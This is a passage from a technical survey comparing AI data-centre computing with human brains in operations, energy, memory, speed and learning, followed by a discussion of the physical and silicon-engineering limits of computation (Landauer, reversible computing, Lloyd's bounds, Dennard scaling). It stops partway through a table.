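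The totals overstate how much computing takes place. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI thinks that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents may have been running at the end of 2025. Running chips also fall well short of their peak speed. If 12 million H100-equivalents averaged 30% of peak, they did about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that equals 7 million brains instead of 40 million. This correction lowers the count by two and a half doublings, but the choice of brain-equivalent can change it by almost 27 doublings, so better data on chips would do little to narrow the range of brain counts.

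### Two published counts

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates AI computing from electricity use instead of sales. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Sharma subtracts cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI used 5 to 30% of the rest, and multiplies that share by 10^12 FLOP per joule to get 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The assumed efficiency is well below what chipmakers advertise, to allow for time and energy lost in moving data. At Sharma's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, the total is equivalent to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains.

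The two methods agree reasonably well. The stock tripled in 2025, so at the end of 2024 it was nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, with a peak speed of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Sharma's range for sustained work is 14 to 83% of that peak. The agreement gives some confidence in the number of operations but not in the number of brains, which comes from dividing the operations by an assumed figure for one brain. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a yardstick and does not claim that this many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

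*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many individual digital minds will exist. It defines a digital mind as an AI system with several of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller adds up the likely demand for such systems, from virtual friends to replacements for office workers, and separately projects how much chip capacity will exist and what share of it could go to them. Together, the two methods suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though the 95% interval covers several orders of magnitude.

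The hundreds of millions of digital minds and the 60 million brain-equivalents are counted in very different units. If one model on one cluster of chips plays a hundred virtual friends for a hundred users, Shiller counts a hundred minds. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, so the 2026 stock has enough peak arithmetic for about 60 billion such conversations at once, a thousand times its number of brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each. This fits Shiller's view that people's interest in digital minds and comfort with them will probably limit the numbers before computing does.

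### Energy per word

A brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700, but the chip may get much more done in the same time. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired hardware, therefore compares their energy use per word. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so the brain uses 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 joules per word. The review takes public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips and doubles the energy per token, because a word averages about two tokens. The models used clearly less energy per word than the speakers' brains.

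A brain also sees, hears and keeps the body running while its owner talks, but Olin-Ammentorp argues that the energy for these jobs belongs in the total because a brain can't switch them off. Including the support that brains and computers need makes the comparison even less favourable to the brain. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, which raises the energy per spoken word fivefold to 30 joules, while an AI data centre draws only about twice the rated power of its chips.

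A bigger problem is that the amount of work behind each word varies. A person who writes 500 careful words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. A model that reasons at length may generate thousands of tokens before it gives a hundred-word answer. For whole answers, Epoch AI gives only a loose upper limit, which is that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds. A 1,000-watt oven uses 10,000 joules in that time, as much as a brain uses in a little over eight minutes. People take longer than that to answer some questions, but they answer many in seconds.

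The machines' low energy per word also depends on batching, or processing many users' requests at the same time. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes per second, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which fills 70 gigabytes, needs at least 21 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic would take only 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed, so with a single user the chip's arithmetic circuits would be idle almost all the time. If the chip still drew its full 700 watts, each word would take about 30 joules, five times as much as a spoken word.

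A hundred users can share each reading of the parameters, which would cut the cost to about 0.3 joules per word, plus whatever it takes to handle each user's own text. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula for the energy per token,

*E*(*b*) ≈ (*mb* + *k*) / *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*,

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy for loading the parameters once, and *m* is the extra energy for each request. In a large batch *k*/*b* almost vanishes and only *m* remains, but every user waits longer for the next token.

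A brain is efficient without batching. Olin-Ammentorp compares today's AI to a large airliner, which carries hundreds of people faster than any bird but is useless for delivering one small message to one address, as carrier pigeons did for centuries. A chatbot with millions of users can nearly always fill its batches, but a robot with its own onboard computer usually can't. In that case, the brain may well use less energy than the robot's computer to produce the same words.

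### Energy per synaptic event

Language might be a poor basis for comparing a brain with a machine, so Olin-Ammentorp also compares single operations. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, a 20-watt brain handles

(10^14 to 10^15) × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 to 35 trillion

synaptic events per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey were below even the lower figure, although some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or exceeded it. By Epoch AI's specifications, an H100 does about 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt its server draws, and the newer GB200 does about 2.7 trillion. Olin-Ammentorp expects that within a decade a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic event.

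Sharma, by contrast, estimates that the brain does 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more computing per joule than present machines. The papers differ mostly in how much computing they attribute to the brain. Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation per synaptic event, or 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 per second, while Sharma assumes 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Sharma describes the gap as an advantage in pattern recognition, but derives it from the assumed figure rather than from a test of people against machines.

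Both assumptions are defensible. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. At 100, the brain would perform 350 to 3,500 trillion FLOP per second per watt, far more than any chip. But a synaptic event could also count as less than one operation, as a transistor switching does.

How the world's AI data centres compare with human brains depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of the state of New York. If a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, those data centres matched the computing power of 40 million brains, which would run on only 0.8 gigawatts. If a brain is equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s, they matched 4 billion brains, which would need 80 gigawatts, probably more than the data centres drew.

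Machines use far more power than brains if a brain-equivalent is set at a higher figure, such as 10^16 FLOP/s. Sharma calculates that, at present efficiency, humanity's entire power use of about 2 × 10^13 watts could run 2 billion such brain-equivalents. The world's eight billion human brains use 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of that.

### Memory

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's long-term storage at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits. The 4.7 bits come from work by Bartol and colleagues (2015) on how much synapses vary, and correspond to about 26 distinguishable strengths (2^4.7). Sharma cites the same work for 4.7 states per synapse, which would be only 2.2 bits, but uses a rounded total of 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes.

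An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the largest memory on any of the 170 chips in the survey is 288 gigabytes. The brain's synapses could hold 200 to 2,000 times as much as the chip with the most memory. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 8,000 terabytes, which is 14 to 136 times what one brain's synapses could hold.

The total stock of chips matches far fewer brains in memory than in operations. If every H100-equivalent had 80 gigabytes, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would have 1.6 million terabytes, as much as 2,700 to 27,000 brains. In operations, they match 40 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The chips can therefore perform far more operations per byte of memory than the brain appears to.

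A machine may not need as much memory as a brain. A model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 100 gigabytes, less than 0.2% of the lowest estimate for the brain, and models of about that size can write and program competently. The range of 59 to 590 terabytes is also an estimate of the brain's capacity. Nobody knows how much of that capacity a person uses, or how much of the stored information would be useful to a machine without a body to control.

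A few dozen hard drives could store 590 terabytes cheaply, but they are far too slow to supply a processor that must read its parameters for every token. Synapses avoid this problem because they store and process information in the same place.

### Speed

Computers have much faster components than the brain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives neurons a peak rate of about 200 spikes per second and a modern processor about 2 billion clock ticks per second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along axons at up to 120 metres per second. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times the top axon speed.

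A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second takes 1.25 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so computers in different cities could in principle exchange signals as quickly as the front and back of a brain. Relative to its clock speed, though, a large machine communicates slowly. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, so a signal between two chips 300 metres apart takes at least 2,000 ticks.

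A machine's overall speed also doesn't rise in proportion to the speed of its parts. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example can generate at most 47 tokens, or about 24 words, per second on one H100. That is only seven times as fast as speech, although the chip's clock is ten million times as fast as a neuron. For every token, the chip must pass 70 gigabytes of parameters through a much smaller set of arithmetic circuits, whereas all the brain's synapses can work at once.

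People can recognise about ten images per second. A neuron can fire at most 20 times in the tenth of a second available for each image, so the brain must recognise it in a short series of steps, with vast numbers of neurons active in parallel.

Machines read much faster than they write. A model has to write one token at a time, but it can process many tokens of an existing text together, without loading its parameters again for each one. At peak speed, the same H100 could read about 14,000 tokens, or 7,000 words, per second. That is 2,000 times the speed at which people talk, and the chip would still be far faster than speech if it achieved only a fraction of its peak.

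### Learning

A human body uses about 100 watts, so 25 years of life take about 22 megawatt-hours. That is about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Olin-Ammentorp, who counts the whole body because people use all of it to gather the experience they learn from. Leading models need much more. At Sharma's figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would take about 140 gigawatt-hours, or about 6,300 times the energy a person uses in 25 years.

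People also learn from far less language. Someone who listened to speech for eight hours a day would hear about 880 million words in 25 years, or 1.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, about 18,000 times as many.

This comparison is partly unfair to machines. A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model trained from scratch starts with random parameters and has to learn everything from its data. The word count also leaves out what a child learns from sights, sounds and touch, and the energy figure leaves out the energy used by parents and teachers.

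The energy comparison also changes once a developer copies the trained model, because training happens only once. Spread over a million copies, the 140 gigawatt-hours used for training comes to 140 kilowatt-hours each, which a human body uses in about two months.

Copying can't replace learning on the job. People can use a new fact as soon as they hear it, and sleep and practice turn some of what they learn into lasting knowledge or skill. Most language models' parameters stop changing when training ends. The models can use new information while it is in the text they are processing, and they can keep notes, but adding it to their parameters takes more training. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this can make a model much more expensive to use in a place where much is unfamiliar.

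### Which comparisons support a verdict

Machines are clearly ahead of brains in the speed of their parts, how fast they take in text, and how easily they can pass on what one of them has learned. The whole stock of machines also has more memory than any one brain and does more operations, even if a brain does 10^21 FLOP/s. A brain needs less energy and text to learn, and it can store more than any single chip. Machines that serve many users at once use less energy per word than a brain, provided that the words are of similar quality and the models don't generate too much text before the answer.

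Either machines or brains could use less energy per operation, depending on which reasonable assumptions one makes about a synaptic event. Estimates of total computing capacity are also inconclusive. In mid-2026 the world's chips were equivalent to somewhere between 60 and 6 billion human minds, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about brains, which better data on chips can't reduce.

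## Physical theory: the least energy, time and space a computation needs

Some limits on computing follow from thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and the speed of light, so they hold for any machine. Physicists can calculate them without knowing how future computers will be built.

### The Landauer limit

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release at least *kT* of heat (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that such a minimum applies only to operations that destroy information.

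The simplest such operation is erasing one bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. A bit can be modeled as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1.

1. Before the erasure, the particle is equally likely to be in either well. The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, so the bit's entropy is *k* ln 2.
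2. After the erasure, the particle is certainly in the left well. Two possible states have become one, and the entropy is *k* ln 1, or zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the bit and its surroundings can't fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least the *k* ln 2 that the bit lost.
4. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*. So at least *kT* ln 2 of heat must leave the bit.

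Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin (27 °C) takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this second figure as a benchmark for AI.

Ordinary logic destroys information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate takes in two bits of information and puts out about 0.8, so each operation loses about 1.2 bits.

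The limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could erase a bit while releasing a hundredth as much heat as one at 300 kelvin. On Earth this would save no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. Running at a lower temperature would save energy only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

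### Testing the limit

Nobody could measure such small amounts of heat for half a century. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe in full the first test, which they and three colleagues published in 2012. They used a laser to trap a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. The laser jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, which created two wells where the bead could sit, one for each value of a bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again.

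The slower they did this, the less heat the bead released. The team extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure and got an average of 0.72 *kT*, compared with a predicted 0.69 *kT* (*kT* ln 2). But at most about 95% of runs ended in the correct well, and the team averaged the heat over only those successful runs.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure by using computer-controlled electric forces to hold a smaller particle behind a higher barrier. Erasure took 0.71 *kT* of energy, with an error of 0.03. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side, so it ended up in a random well and no information was lost. This took only 0.05 *kT*. The control is the more telling result because it links the energy used to the loss of information rather than to handling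 the particle.

Other groups have tested very different kinds of memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) reports that erasing bits stored in tiny magnets released heat within two standard deviations of Landauer's limit. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (Neri and López-Suárez, 2016) reports heat close to the limit for a micromechanical device.

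These figures cover only the memory itself. In the 2012 experiment, the laser's power was at least 15 milliwatts, so in ten seconds it delivered at least 0.15 joules, or about 5 × 10^19 times the Landauer limit. The tests support the theory, but none of them demonstrated an energy-efficient computer.

In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using 78% of the *kT* ln 2 limit, but they conclude that the limit still holds. They stored the bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam. Their controller delayed its force until the beam had moved slightly past the midpoint, which drew energy out of the motion and in effect cooled the beam. To do this, the controller had to store which side the beam had come from. Clearing that memory also takes energy, which the 78% leaves out.

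### What speed and reliability add

An erasure reaches the Landauer limit only if it takes forever. For a memory like the bead in water, the least average work for an erasure lasting a time *τ* is

*W* = *kT* (ln 2 + *B*/*τ*),

where *B* is roughly the time the particle takes to drift from one well to the other by random motion. In the bead experiment *B* was about 8 seconds, so an erasure at twice the Landauer limit took about 12 seconds.

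Smaller memories that respond faster can be erased much more quickly for the same energy. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air. Its *B* was about 4 milliseconds, so an erasure at twice the limit is about 2,000 times faster than with the bead. When they erased the bit in less than about two vibrations, heat had no time to escape, so the memory warmed up and the simple formula failed. The simplest way of moving the wells also became unreliable at these speeds, so the group trained a neural network to find better ones. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the learned method cut the work to a quarter.

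Erasing a bit may also take a minimum amount of time. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that this minimum is about *ħ*/*kT*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant *h* divided by 2π. At room temperature, that is about 25 millionths of a billionth of a second, far shorter than any current chip's clock cycle.

Real memory circuits can produce more heat when they operate more slowly, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements of this effect. A likely reason is that current leaks through such circuits for as long as they are switched on.

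Storing a bit reliably takes energy because random thermal motion can carry a particle over the barrier and flip the bit. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the bead stayed in its well for about 10 seconds behind a barrier of 2.2 *kT*, and for about 3,000 seconds behind one of 8 *kT*. This fits the rule that each additional *kT* multiplies the waiting time by about 2.7. By that rule, the bead would need a barrier of 17 *kT* to hold its bit for a year on average. A memory with a trillion such bits would need a barrier of 45 *kT* for each bit to average one error a year across the whole memory.

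In principle, a machine can recover the energy it used to raise a barrier by lowering the barrier slowly. But a circuit that dissipates 45 *kT* at every switch uses 65 times the Landauer limit, even if it is otherwise perfect.

A machine that tolerates mistakes can use less energy. If an erasure succeeds with probability *p*, the least heat is

*kT* [ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The least energy needed to erase a bit is 0.64 *kT* when 99% of erasures succeed and 0.19 *kT* when 80% do. Errors that frequent would make most programs useless, though some AI tasks tolerate a little noise.

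### Computing without erasure

Landauer's argument gives no minimum energy for an operation that loses no information. The best-known logic gate of this kind is the Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. It takes in three bits and puts out three. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits, so no information is lost. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. With suitable inputs, Toffoli gates can carry out any logical function.

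A long computation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would bring the heat back. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way round this in 1973:

1. Run the program forwards with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blanks.

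Only the input and the answer remain, and the machine has erased nothing. Reilly and Lloyd note that Lecerf had already shown in 1963 that reversible computation was possible, in a paper cited only once in the next three decades. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Toffoli described a mechanical version in which frictionless billiard balls compute by colliding.

Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to record all of them. In 1989 he showed how to save memory by taking more steps. The later version splits the program into stretches and saves the machine's state only at some of the points between them. The machine goes back to clear old saved states and recomputes them when necessary. With 1,024 stretches, it never needs more than 11 saved states at once, but it runs stretches 59,049 times (3^10), each time forwards and then backwards, which takes over a hundred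 times as many steps as the original program.

Xue and Ratner point out in *Molecular Electronics* that a reversible computer must also run slowly, because friction and electrical resistance waste more energy when things move fast. For slow enough devices, the heat per step is proportional to the speed, so spreading the work across more, slower machines saves energy. Ten machines running at a tenth of the speed do as much work per second as one fast machine and together release a tenth of the heat.

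The heat can't fall to zero, because real parts make errors and correcting an error discards information. If one step in a million flips a bit by mistake, correction has to remove about 2 × 10^-5 bits of entropy per step. The minimum heat per step is then nearly 50,000 times below the Landauer limit for erasing a full bit. Preparing blank memory also takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine can appear to learn using almost no energy if somebody else supplies it with blank memory and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it.

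There is some experimental support for the principle, besides the control run by Jun and colleagues. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which electric charge moved through a resistor without any loss of information, and the heat was far less than *kT* ln 2. (Companies are now trying to build reversible chips, but whether they work well enough is a matter of engineering.)

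### The fastest and densest computer

Thermodynamics limits how little energy a computation can waste. Quantum mechanics also seems to limit how fast a machine can run with the energy it contains. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least

*t* = *h* / 4*E*

to change into a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one with certainty. Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. This is the time for switching back and forth between two states. A long sequence of different states takes twice as long per change, so one joule allows about 3 × 10^33 changes per second. Dividing the energy among many parts makes each part slower but leaves the total the same.

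The theorem concerns the energy a machine has, which it could in principle reuse. A machine needs only 3.3 × 10^-19 joules, the energy of a photon of orange light, to make 10^15 changes of state per second. A floating-point operation involves many changes of state, but even at a million changes per operation, 10^15 operations per second would need less than a trillionth of a joule.

Hans Bremermann proposed a limit of this kind in 1962. He treated the whole mass of a computer as energy, using *E* = *mc*², and arrived at *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd (2000) writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics. Bremermann's figure is within a factor of four of the one Lloyd derives from the newer theorem.

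The corresponding limit on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Only a black hole actually reaches the Bekenstein bound for its size.

### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, from *E* = *mc*². The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits the rate of computation to 4*E*/*h*, so this computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

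To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated the energy as light filling the litre and calculated its maximum entropy, which gives about 2 × 10^31 bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound, which applies to any arrangement of energy, not just ordinary radiation. Each bit would flip about 10^19 times a second. In the time light takes to cross the machine, a bit could flip about ten billion times, so almost all computing would have to take place in parallel.

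These numbers depend on extreme assumptions: the computer turns all its mass into energy used for logic operations, stores each bit in the smallest physical system that can hold it, and is perfectly controlled. Its memory would be hotter than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

The machine could get rid of errors only by radiating them away through its surface, so it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's power output.

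A less extreme version stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter, or about 10^25 bits. If the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic operations, each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, giving 10^40 operations per second. An H100 chip does about 2 × 10^15, so reaching 10^40 would take 82 doublings. Reaching the maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 would take 118 doublings, or 236 years at one doubling every two years. Xue and Ratner similarly estimated that Moore's law would take about 250 years to close the gap.

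### Is a change of state an operation?

Lloyd's speed calculation assumes that each logical operation needs its own complete change of state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a counterexample: a quantum computer with a counter that records which step the program has reached. In quantum mechanics the counter needn't have one definite value, so Jordan spreads it into a wave that covers about as many steps as the program contains.

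As the wave moves along the line of steps, each new state overlaps heavily with the one before, so the machine passes through only about three fully distinct states, however long the program is. A broad wave also has very little energy. Idle steps at both ends of the line ensure that no work has been done at the start and that nearly all of it is likely to be finished at the end. The longer the program, the more operations per second the machine performs for each joule it contains, with no upper limit.

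This doesn't mean that computers could be infinitely fast. Making Jordan's machine faster at a fixed energy, rather than lowering its energy use at a fixed speed, would require stronger forces between its parts as programs get longer. Nobody knows whether such a machine could withstand noise. Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, but argues that a limit would have to account for how densely a machine's parts can be packed and how fast signals can travel between them.

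The Margolus–Levitin theorem is not in doubt, but *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone doesn't determine computing speed. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is therefore better understood as the result of one way of counting operations than as a proven maximum for useful work.

### Signals and heat in a large machine

The speed of light constrains even ordinary chips. Light travels 15 centimetres in one tick of the 2-gigahertz clock in the earlier example. For a processor to request a number from memory and receive it within one tick, the memory must therefore be within 7.5 centimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.8 litres. At 20 gigahertz, the radius shrinks to 7.5 millimetres and the volume to about 1.8 millilitres, a thousandth as much. Signals in real wires travel slower than light, so the memory must be even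 closer.

Making a machine larger also delays the signals between its parts. With a thousand times as many parts, packed equally densely, it is ten times as wide, and an average signal takes ten times as long. Light would need 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, about 34 times as long as the fastest nerve signals take to cross a brain. Such delays would hardly matter for work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering millions of separate questions. But a calculation in which each step needs the previous result from the far side of the machine would gain nothing from the extra size.

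Heat is the other problem, because a machine produces it throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Doubling a machine's width, height and depth gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface. If every litre produces as much heat as before, twice as much must pass through each square metre of surface. Pumping coolant through the inside helps, but the coolant takes up space and still has to carry the heat out.

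In empty space, a machine can lose heat only by radiation. A perfectly black surface at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts per square metre, enough to remove the heat from 1.6 × 10^23 bit erasures per second at the Landauer limit. To erase bits faster, a machine at that temperature needs more surface area, whatever its volume. Reversible computing eases this limit because more parts running more slowly can do the same work with less heat.

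### How much room theory leaves

The table shows how many brains' worth of ordinary computing a given power supply could support at the Landauer limit. It assumes a temperature of 300 kelvin, a brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and 512 erased bits per operation, the earlier figure for an efficient 8-bit multiplication. The power of sunlight is its intensity above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre, times the area of the Earth's disc.

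| Power supply | Watts | Erasures per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 20 | 7 × 10^21 | 14,000 |
| A large data centre | 10^9 | 3.5 × 10^29 | 680 billion |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^37 | 1.2 × 10^20 |

On the central estimate, one brain-equivalent needs 1.5 milliwatts at this limit, so a gigawatt could support about 85 times as many brain-equivalents as there are people. Even if matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, the minimum would be 1.5 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles use. Thermodynamics therefore gives no reason to expect computers to stop short of the computing power of one human brain, or of all human brains together.

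If each operation erases 512 bits, Landauer's limit allows 6.8 × 10^17 operations per joule, about 250,000 times as many as Nvidia's GB200 performs. Efficiency could therefore double 18 more times, which would take 43 years if it keeps doubling every 2.4 years, as it has in large AI clusters. Circuits that erased only eight bits per operation would allow six more doublings, and reversible computing could allow more.

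A lower limit on energy rules out devices that use less, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one that comes close. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons real computers use many orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, including precise timing, switching voltages, leaking current and moving data to and from memory. Thermodynamics doesn't determine how far engineers can reduce this energy use, and progress in silicon could stall with most of the 18 doublings unused. Similarly, drag, noise and the price of fuel have kept airliners cruising at about 250 metres per second since the 1960s, less than a millionth of the speed of light.

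## Engineering analyses: how far silicon chips can go

Chipmakers build nearly all processors with a technology called CMOS, in which silicon transistors act as switches. A voltage on the transistor's gate turns a current on or off. For about thirty years, engineers could make these switches smaller, faster and more efficient at the same time. That ended around 2005, and chips have since improved in more complicated ways.

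### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's voltages shrink along with its dimensions, as an appendix to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) explains. Suppose that everything shrinks by a factor *s*. A gate stores charge, and its capacitance *C* (the charge it holds per volt) is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation under it, so *C* falls by a factor *s*. Switching on and off uses an energy of *CV*², where *V* is the voltage, so that energy falls by *s*³. The transistor can also switch *s* times as fast, and *s*² as many transistors fit in the same area. The power per unit of area is therefore multiplied by

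*s*² × (1/*s*³) × *s* = 1.

A denser, faster chip gives off no more heat than the old one. The table compares this with what happens if the voltage stays the same.

| | Voltage shrinks too | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 1/*s*³ | 1/*s* | 1/*s* |
| Clock speed | *s* | *s* | 1 |
| Transistors per area | *s*² | *s*² | *s*² |
| Power per area | 1 | *s*² | *s* |

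In a typical new generation, *s* was about 1.4. If the voltage stayed fixed and the clock kept speeding up, the heat from each square millimetre would double every generation.

The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak when they are off. Each transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and below it the current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts. The 60-millivolt figure is (*kT*/*q*) ln 10, where *q* is the charge of an electron, so it depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts makes an idle transistor leak 100 times as much. Lowering only the supply voltage makes the transistor slow.

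*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage grew from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10% at 100 nanometres. The supply voltage stalled near one volt. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), the gate's insulation had also become too thin to shrink further, and clock speeds have been flat since 2007. In two decades the voltage has fallen only to about 0.7 volts, which halves *CV*².

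Chipmakers greatly reduced leakage by switching to transistors that have a raised fin of silicon with a gate around three of its sides. In the early 2000s, the industry had forecast that leakage would dominate power use by the end of the decade, but by 2014 one study found that it took less than 2% of a processor's energy. The 60-millivolt rule still applies to these transistors, though, so Dennard scaling did not resume.

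Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Heat also limits how many transistors can switch at once. According to the last column of the table, a chip with a fixed power budget can use only 71% of its area at full speed after one generation and 36% after three. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon, and they often fill it with circuits that do special jobs, such as decoding video, and are off most of the time.

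AI chips take specialisation further. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy handling instructions rather than doing arithmetic, whereas a GPU shares one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units that all perform the same operation. This suits neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, but designers can remove the overhead of handling instructions only once.

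### A limit for silicon

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become if designers optimised it for nothing else. They chose 4-bit arithmetic, the cheapest format that seems useful for AI, and added up two costs. One is the energy to switch the transistors, and the other is the energy to charge the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*².

*Q* is the energy lost per transistor switch, and *N* is the number of switches per FLOP. In the second term, *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* is the average wire length, and *V* is the supply voltage. The model assumes one wire per switch, so *N* has the same range in both terms.

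| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to keep bits reliable |
| *N* | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, without or with overhead |
| *C* | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| *L* | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing between transistor gates |
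| *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Laboratory circuits and the industry's forecast |

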